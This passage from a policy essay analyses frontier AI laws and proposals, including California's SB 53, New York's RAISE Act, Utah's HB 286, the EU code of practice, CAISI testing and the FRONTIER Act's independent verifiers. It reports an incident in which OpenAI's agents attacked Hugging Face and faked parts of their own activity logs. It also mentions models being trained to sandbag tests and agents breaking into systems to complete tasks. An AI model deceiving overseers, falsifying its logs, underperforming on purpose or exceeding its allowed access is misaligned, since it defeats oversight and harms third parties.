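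The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, each fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties under the law but faces no such fine for neglecting them. A large developer can be liable for breaking its own framework, and for making materially misleading statements about its compliance unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

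Support for the law ranged from endorsement to something closer to toleration. Jacobs reported in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Anthropic openly backed the bill in its final stages, while OpenAI said it was encouraged that the law might fit with future federal rules and Meta called it a constructive step. Andreessen Horowitz liked some of the provisions for startups but thought the law could slow innovation and help the largest companies consolidate their power. The worry about consolidation is hard to reconcile with the $500 million threshold, which spares smaller companies most of the work. The Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill.

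Other critics thought it did too little. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, argued that safety and liability provisions in the bill had been traded away after industry lobbying. The California State Assembly analysis described the approach as "very light-touch", which is largely why Ball and companies that had fought SB 1047 could accept it.

### New York's RAISE Act

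Amendments to New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) brought it closer to California's law. The version the legislature first passed barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, dropped that ban and relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

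Some differences remain, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also sets a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations, requires large developers to keep filings on their ownership and business up to date, and lets state officials write further rules. Illinois has since adopted a similar framework, also with a 72-hour deadline.

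A three-day deadline warns officials sooner than a fifteen-day one, but a company may know very little three days after finding a problem. People who value early warning would accept a rough first report and expect corrections, while those who mainly want accurate facts for lawmakers would rather wait. So the two sides can agree on incident reporting and still want different deadlines, although that disagreement should be easier to settle than the old dispute about banning releases.

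### What the Hugging Face attack revealed

SB 53's incident-reporting rule did not apply in its first prominent test, in the summer of 2026. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. It covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm large enough to count as a catastrophic risk under the law. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring is covered only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The deception clause came closest to applying, because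 the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Nobody was hurt, and the state evidently did not think that the other conditions were met.

Three of those four definitions apply only after someone has been harmed. A report made after people have died may help investigators and prevent a repetition, but it is a poor early warning. The narrow wording helped developers, who would not have to report every flaw they found in a test. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended it, saying the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable. In this case, however, the safety-first side had accepted a light reporting duty and did not get the warning that was its main reason for wanting companies to report.

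OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, on July 21. It also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what had happened. However, it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

California learned more by investigating. On November 16, 2026, it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had told the public or outside researchers had found. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its inquiry. No court has yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney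 general.

The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the case in the same terms. The state could therefore act without relying on the new incident rule, but it did so months after the attack and with the powers of a law enforcement agency.

This lends some support to the objection that disclosure laws produce empty paperwork. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can read the frameworks and model reports, but leading developers published similar documents before the law existed. The state's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, so outsiders can't yet count the reports or infer much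 from their absence. The more important legal change is that a large developer can now be fined for ignoring its own published plan. That duty will be useful only if plans are specific enough for violations to be identified and someone checks compliance.

In August, OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. No major AI lab had previously called for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The proposed wording closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover an agent that escaped onto the internet without affecting anyone's confidential data.

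Constantin calls SB 53 a law that OpenAI once fought. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more cautious, and probably right to be. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking him to align state rules with federal and international ones and warning about the cost of fragmented regulation, but the letter did not mention SB 53. OpenAI has changed its emphasis, but it is hard to tell from the proposal whether it now shares the safety-first reasons for disclosure or wants a rule that its competitors must follow too.

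### Protecting employees who speak up

Whistleblower protection ought to be one of the easier points of agreement. It doesn't restrict how a company builds a model, and it places little burden on honest companies. It also gives the government information without requiring a large staff of inspectors. Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about the rest of SB 1047, but both thought its whistleblower protections were close to ideal.

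SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. The protection does not cover disclosures to journalists. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

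The law defines employees narrowly, protecting only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that this excludes contractors, consultants, outside auditors and staff who work on other things. An engineer who discovers a danger while improving a chatbot's memory might not be protected.

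California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap, since it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53. It helps less when a company does something dangerous but legal. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose and follow their own plans, so a company with an undemanding plan could take serious risks without breaking the law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in 2025 by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, would go further by protecting people who report serious dangers as well as violations. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft lacks California's requirements for an anonymous internal channel and a clear notice of employees' rights. Those requirements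 matter because California's lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

### Trade secrets

A company can reasonably fear that a detailed report will help its competitors. Ball and Kokotajlo tried to avoid this by asking companies to reveal what a model can do, but not how they built it. Learning that a capability is possible helps a rival, but much less than learning the method would.

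SB 53 lets developers redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Allowing redactions makes the law easier for companies to accept. But it also lets them initially decide what the public may see, and extensive redactions could turn a useful report into the empty paperwork that critics expect.

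The objection is strongest against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Training data is part of how a company builds a model, so information about it is much closer to a valuable secret than a summary of safety tests is.

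The case has since reached an appeals court. The Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that joined a brief supporting the law, says the outcome could influence transparency rules nationwide. A ruling for xAI might encourage a challenge to SB 53, although its redaction clause would give California a better defense.

### The fear of licensing

Innovation-first skeptics also suspect that disclosure is a first step toward licensing. In the previous section's invented example, that suspicion was enough to make the skeptic oppose an otherwise worthwhile disclosure rule.

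Supporters of disclosure have given skeptics some grounds to suspect that it will lead to further regulation. Ziosi and her co-authors write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing its deployment. Ball, who served on the report's advisory group and has since joined OpenAI, evidently did not object to the project. Newsom also signed bills on independent audits within a year of signing SB 53.

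Much of the demand for stricter rules came from the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI revealed without any legal duty to do so, so disclosure requirements cannot explain all of it. None of California's new duties require a developer to get permission before a release. Ball and Kokotajlo likewise said that safety cases should not need a regulator's approval.

Still, the promise to gather facts before regulating further somewhat favors regulation. Alarming evidence would give lawmakers a reason to add duties, but SB 53 would stay in force even if the evidence were reassuring, because it has no expiry date. Skeptics who believe the dangers are small therefore have no assurance that being right would lead to a lighter law.

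### Utah's HB 286

The White House's opposition to a Republican bill in Utah suggests that even a light disclosure law may not satisfy the innovation-first side. Doug Fiefia, a state representative who had worked in sales at Google, proposed HB 286 for the 2026 session. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill much like SB 53. HB 286 used the same computing threshold, placed its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and required them to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days.

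The bill also went beyond SB 53 in some respects. It would have required developers of chatbots with a million monthly users to publish a child protection plan if minors could foreseeably use the chatbots, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". HB 286 then died in the Senate.

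"Unfixable" suggests that the White House objected to a state writing such a law at all, since legislators could have removed the child protection plans or the lawsuits if those were the only problem. That would be consistent with Trump's executive order against state AI laws two months earlier, though the letter's quoted words don't prove it. Someone who holds that view could accept every duty in HB 286 in a federal law and still oppose it in Utah.

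The defeat did not show that Republican voters disliked the bill, either. In June Fiefia, who wrote it, challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote. Voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI, but writing the bill did not keep him from winning.

### Europe's code of practice

European law already required disclosure, and companies had to decide how to comply. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025. It has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in that category. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers show that they were following the law. The code has chapters on transparency,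 copyright, and safety and security.

Under the safety chapter, as under SB 53, developers write a safety framework, report on each model and notify officials of serious incidents. But the chapter has them send the full documents to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials therefore see much more than Californian officials do, though the public may see less than it does in California.

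Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. When it signed, Google warned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach.

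These decisions are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. Google seems to have signed more out of acquiescence than enthusiasm. xAI's partial signature is more informative, because the company accepted a detailed set of duties on catastrophic risk when it could have rejected the entire code, as Meta did. xAI later sued California to protect its training data, but Musk had also supported SB 1047. His company seems to object more to revealing how it builds its models than to explaining how it keeps them safe.

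The Digital Omnibus, an EU law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2, 2028. It left the duties on general-purpose models in force, and on August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3 percent would be $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

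The postponement spared many businesses that only use AI or build it into their products, and kept the rules for a small number of model developers. American disclosure laws draw roughly the same line with their computing and revenue thresholds. However, the postponement may owe less to agreement between the two approaches than to the fact that the technical standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were not ready.

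## Testing and audits: who examines the models

SB 53 lets a developer set its own danger thresholds, run its own tests and write its own account of the results. Outsiders can check that account in several ways. For example, a company might promise to hold back any model that scores above 60 percent on a test of weapons chemistry. A test would measure the model's score. A compliance audit would establish whether the company ran the test and kept its promise. In an adequacy assessment, reviewers would judge whether 60 percent was a sensible limit and whether the company should have considered dangers other than weapons chemistry.

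Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to testing. Several large developers and many safety advocates also accept compliance audits, although the Trump administration has so far kept outside review voluntary. Adequacy assessments are harder to agree on because someone outside the company has to decide how much danger is acceptable. SB 1047's opponents were disputing much the same decision when they objected to the words "unreasonable risk".

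### How government testing works

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, cannot make a company hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. In its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) said it had formally committed to working with CAISI on evaluations of its models' national security capabilities. Under such an agreement, officials examine a model before its release for abilities such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The company still decides whether to release the model.

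A chemistry test that CAISI developed with Scale AI shows some of what officials can learn this way. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn widely distributed tests and then score misleadingly well on them. The roughly 30 frontier models it tested were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67 percent of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. Officials who read these results know roughly how much help a novice might get from a model, but they still have to decide whether that is too much.

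President Trump expanded government testing of AI models in June 2026, after weeks of argument inside his administration. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft of his executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Trump planned to sign a version on May 21 but held off because he was concerned that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, says that David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns. The order Trump signed on June 2 asks developers to let federal agencies review their most advanced models 30 days before release. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licenses or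 permits.

Critics on each side faulted the order's review process for different reasons. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, complained that companies could still release powerful models, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports. Dean Ball worried that the process might become compulsory in practice. He thought the order raised the risk of an unofficial licensing system by classifying much of the testing, and he preferred that CAISI, a civilian agency, do most of the work in the open. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, also doubted that the review was really voluntary, since a company would face heavy pressure to cooperate after an alarming result.

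The administration has given neither side much to judge. On August 3 it said it had finalized the testing framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) noted that it had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that the administration still had not published the framework. Officials have a good reason to keep test questions secret, but the reason for withholding the starting date is less clear.

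### Why both sides want a stronger CAISI

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of the documents discussed here use the old name. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, which carries an Associated Press report, says the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It hired a director in April and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the post permanently since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

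More money for CAISI is one of the cheaper proposals in AI policy, and people who disagree about much else support it. OpenAI published its plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the same day as Trump's order. The plan asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive salaries, and give it access to classified computers. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, wants heavy investment in CAISI's technical staff. So does thezvi, who is far more worried about catastrophe than King appears to be and calls this part of OpenAI's plan necessary.

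Their reasons overlap only partly. King expects CAISI to supply respected measurements to companies as well as officials, and to track how American models compare with foreign ones. He adds that Congress can benefit from its expertise without putting it in charge of regulation. Ball supports it partly because a capable civilian tester makes a licensing system less likely. Safety-first advocates need the same measurements because no one can enforce stricter rules without them. This is what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, and it could last for some time, because better testing is useful to all of them whatever they do with the results.

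The common ground on testing has not yet led to more money for CAISI. The Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029, ten times its present budget. The narrower bill that replaced the draft in July does not include this funding.

There is also less agreement about who should control the testers. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention, and perhaps more money. The critics' fear should trouble innovation-first supporters too, since political appointees could also delay good results for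 companies they don't favor.

### Making the tests compulsory

OpenAI favors eventually requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. But CAISI could not block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

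The deadline protects developers from a slow agency, which is the innovation-first side's most practical objection to mandatory testing. It also makes the requirement's strength depend on the agency's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, observes that the rule would not have real force until CAISI had enough people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. If CAISI had to examine 30 models in a year, the number Scale tried on its chemistry questions, its whole budget would come to about $330,000 per model. Congress could therefore leave the rule in place but weaken it by not raising CAISI's budget.

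Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a much stricter plan in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would place the testing program in the Energy Department and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system without taking part. Both plans make testing compulsory, but under OpenAI's plan a developer could ignore CAISI and still release its model.

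thezvi accepts a test with a deadline and no veto, on the grounds that it would hardly slow anyone down. The hard question, in thezvi's view, is what happens when a result is plainly alarming. thezvi expects that the government would act with or without specific authority, and that the major companies would go along. If that is right, a test without a veto is closer to a licensing system than its innovation-first supporters would like, and its limits would depend on officials' judgment in an emergency.

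### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Private examiners could take on much of this work. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would create a federal market for them under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would sort developers into three tiers, each with its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

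| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years |
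| New duties | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the government; hire an auditor every year | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |
| What an outsider checks | Nothing | Whether the company followed its framework | Whether its framework and safeguards are good enough |

The incident rule is broader than California's. It covers any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as an incident.

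The yearly compliance audit resembles a financial audit. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier AI safety but needs no license. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor has access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the developer may require it to read the records on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that breaks its own framework or skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. A month-long violation could cost $30 million, whereas SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation.

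King compares the compliance audit to a professor glancing at an essay to check that the student answered the question. Judging whether the argument is sound takes much longer, and under the bill only the very largest developers would face that kind of scrutiny. This division suits innovation-first supporters because most AI companies would have no duties and smaller frontier developers would have light ones. But a developer could easily pass a compliance audit by publishing an undemanding plan. The Under Secretary would limit this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks, and without those minimums the middle tier would add little safety.

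### What an IVO would decide

The idea of licensed private verifiers goes back at least to 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would set the goal and private regulators would compete to find the best way to reach it. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that AI changes too fast for a legislature to write one testing method into law. Innovation-first advocates make a similar argument for disclosure rules, but Fathom uses it to support considerably more oversight.

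The bill's goal is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO has to consider how likely and how large both are. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 5 percent, because the expected loss is then less than $50 billion. A verifier who puts the chance at 0.1 percent would expect a loss of $1 billion and pass the model, while one who puts it at 10 percent would expect a loss of $100 billion and fail it.

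Two honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence, and the developer chooses which of them to hire. Innovation-first supporters have reason to like a standard that counts benefits as well as dangers. Safety-first advocates may be alarmed that a model with a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe could meet it. Narayanan and Kapoor supported outside audits in their joint essay with the AI Futures Project, but they think nobody can put a meaningful number on catastrophic risk. An IVO would probably need at least a rough estimate of that risk to apply the bill's definition.

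### How a verifier gets and loses its license

To get a license, an organization must submit a plan that describes its tests and measures, how it will tell developers to fix problems, how it will keep up with the technology, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Regulations would also require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their leaders and staff for conflicts of interest.

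An IVO would report at least every six months. It would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft that officials had not seen. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to any recommended fixes, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the response was good enough. If the IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, it would have to send a new report within seven days. The assessments would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

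The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if its plan was misleading, if the IVO departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had found the flaw and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out.

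This last rule gives a verifier a strong reason to look for flaws, but also a reason to report every flaw it can think of, just as a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order unnecessary tests. Readers may then miss the few serious problems in a long report.

Fathom says that verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill would hold them accountable mainly through their licenses, because a licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations would take on the work, since a single mistake could bankrupt them. But a verifier that carelessly approved a disastrous model would lose its business without having to compensate the victims.

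### What follows a bad assessment

Under this part of the bill, a developer can be fined, again up to $1 million a day per violation, if it fails to hire an IVO, denies it access, withholds a required report or misleads the government. It can't be fined just because an IVO finds its safeguards inadequate, but it must say what it will do about the problem, and the public can read a redacted version of the assessment. The Under Secretary can order further assessments and may write rules on when a company must take corrective action. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

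The bill itself therefore leaves a developer considerable freedom after a critical report, unless there is an emergency. Fathom supports the bill but says the government needs more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Innovation-first supporters probably find the adequacy assessment easier to accept because a private verifier's opinion alone would not stop a release. If Congress attached automatic penalties to a critical report, the IVO would become something like a licensing authority for models, and some of that support would probably disappear.

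According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revision of the bill would extend disclosure and audits to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop new models largely without people. Kokotajlo and his colleagues fear this kind of progress inside a company, and tests tied to a model's release may come too late to catch it. Obernolte has been reluctant to endorse the revision, perhaps more because of other provisions, such as its looser preemption clause, than because of the audits.

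### State laws and voluntary promises

California's two new laws deal with the examiners themselves. Chris Lehane endorsed both for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), shortly before Newsom signed them. He writes that SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks, and that AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and sets rules on their independence, transparency and accountability. He does not mention any requirement that developers hire an examiner. The laws may increase the number of trustworthy examiners, but they create less demand for them than the FRONTIER Act would.

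Illinois's SB 315 appears in both OpenAI's federal plan and Rep. Lori Trahan's. OpenAI names it, along with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as a foundation for national legislation that would include yearly compliance audits. SB 53 does not require outside audits, so the audit requirement probably comes from the Illinois law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists the same three laws among those the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets. thezvi thinks all three are too weak to serve as the final federal standard.

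On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* says the administration has not explained how it will monitor such promises. Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign Europe's code of practice, which suggests that companies accept outside auditors when they can choose the auditor and define the task. This is weak evidence that they would accept an auditor with legal powers.

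Earlier that month, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. An embedded evaluator could watch decisions as people make them, while an annual auditor has to reconstruct them from records. Safety-first advocates should value that, because some of the dangers they fear arise long before release. However, a company that invites evaluators in voluntarily also decides what they may see, as OpenAI did when METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO a right to whatever it reasonably needed and require it to describe any material limits in its report.

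### How far OpenAI's support goes

OpenAI accepted compulsory outside review in stages. In June it proposed yearly compliance audits and, for developers above certain capability thresholds, periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organizations. It wanted those assessments mainly to keep officials informed about matters such as security and recursive self-improvement. On September 9 Lehane endorsed the California bills, saying that, because of the recent jump in AI capabilities, the company now supported some it previously had not.

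Six days later, after a meeting with lawmakers, Lehane said of the FRONTIER Act's verification requirement, "we can support it". Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026) reports the remark in Spanish, relaying Politico. This was a larger concession than the June plan because an IVO would judge whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had never before supported a federal mandate for a third party to assess developers' work.

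CBS News reports that OpenAI backed only parts of the bill. The company wants the duties to apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories, and it prefers federal assessment rules to state ones because assessors will handle very sensitive information. Its June plan would also have Congress override state laws on the same risks, and would give neither CAISI nor outside assessors the power to stop a release.

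### Are there enough auditors?

Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge a company's safeguards, and many of them work for the AI companies. King expects a federal market to attract former AI company engineers, insurance experts and staff from the world's AI safety institutes. Former engineers would have the right knowledge, but they would also have friends at their old companies and perhaps own shares in them, so strict independence rules would shrink an already small pool. The bill lets IVOs subcontract specialized work if the subcontractors follow the same rules. OpenAI suggests government grants for new assessment organizations and using AI to help with reviews.

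The bill also delays the duty until examiners exist. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable IVO was licensed, very large developers would have up to a year to hire one. Even if that license came as soon as the rules were ready, a developer could wait about a year and a half after the bill became law, and the first report could take another six months. That schedule is sensible if good verifiers appear, but if none did, or if the Commerce Department was slow to license them, the adequacy requirement would never take effect. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report on the market every year, which would at least make such a failure visible. It would count the licensed IVOs, judge whether they could meet demand and look for threats to their independence.

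### Can an auditor be independent of its client?

The developer would choose and pay its own IVO. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks likewise paid credit rating agencies to rate mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. King argues that competition will reward good verifiers, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer may also prefer a lenient one, and competition would reward that too.

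King's other safeguard, the threat of losing a license, is more convincing. The bill adds to it by sending every report directly to the government and letting the Under Secretary order a second assessment to check the first. A verifier that passed everything would run a real risk of being caught. But it would still collect its client's fees every year, and evidence that it had been too lenient might not appear until something went wrong. The government could remove much of the temptation to be lenient by assigning verifiers to developers and collecting the fees itself. Developers would then lose their choice of verifier, which would end the competition on speed and price that makes the scheme attractive to King.

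### Do audits favor large companies?

When companies ask for rules, people may suspect them of wanting to burden their competitors. Fortune (2026) raised the idea of a "regulatory moat" when OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Most of this objection does not apply to the FRONTIER Act, because smaller rivals would not have to pay for an assessment under its thresholds. A company just above the top threshold spends an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so an assessment costing, say, $20 million would add 0.6 percent to that spending.

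Once IVOs were operating, a growing company that reached the top tier would have 90 days to hire one or face fines of up to $1 million a day. If only three or four IVOs existed and established companies had already booked them, the newcomer could miss the deadline through no fault of its own. Congress could prevent this by extending the deadline for companies that can show they tried to hire one in time.

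The thresholds may also miss dangerous companies. Because a developer has to meet both the revenue and spending tests, one that spent $12 billion on research before selling anything would escape both the top and middle tiers, and owe little beyond reports on its models and incidents. King would apply the rules to any company that met either test. He also objects that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing. To address this, he would let a high score on an approved benchmark qualify a model too.

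### Can anyone measure the danger?

Every kind of examination depends on measurement, and the science of measuring AI systems is young. Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Head Topics, says that earlier tests of AI agents checked only the final outcome, such as whether the agent had booked a flight. Such a test would miss an agent that broke into the airline's database to make the booking. Since the Hugging Face attack, this has been a practical concern. Companies could also learn to game important tests. One reader of thezvi's post suggested that a developer might train a model to score badly if a high score could cancel its release.

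Fathom and King think the IVO system handles this better than a fixed legal test would, because verifiers can change their methods and can lose their licenses if those methods become obsolete. They are right that a legislature should not choose the test. But licensing verifiers does not guarantee that a reliable method exists, and the Under Secretary would have to approve somebody's methods within a few years.

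Compliance audits depend less on good measurement, because an auditor can establish whether a company ran its promised tests even if the tests were poor. This helps explain why companies accept compliance audits more readily, and why safety-first advocates are not satisfied with them. Better measurement would narrow the disagreement about adequacy, which gives both sides another reason to fund CAISI's work. An IVO would still have to judge in every report how large a risk is worth taking for a given benefit.

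## Liability: who pays when AI causes harm

An audit works only if someone has already decided how careful an AI developer should be. Liability leaves that decision to developers but makes them pay if people get hurt. Most of the rules come from tort law, the part of civil law that lets people sue whoever injured them. Both sides have reasons to like this arrangement, but safety-first advocates generally want developers to pay in more cases, while many innovation-first supporters want to protect developers who meet certain conditions.

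### The main legal terms

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI for negligence over the July 2026 attack, it would have had to name a precaution that a careful developer would have taken, such as closer monitoring of the agents, and show that this precaution would have prevented the break-in.

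Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a neighbor's pet tiger. If it bites you, the neighbor owes you compensation whatever precautions they took. Courts apply this rule to activities they consider "abnormally dangerous". If they added frontier AI development to that category, Hugging Face would only have to prove that OpenAI's agents had caused the damage.

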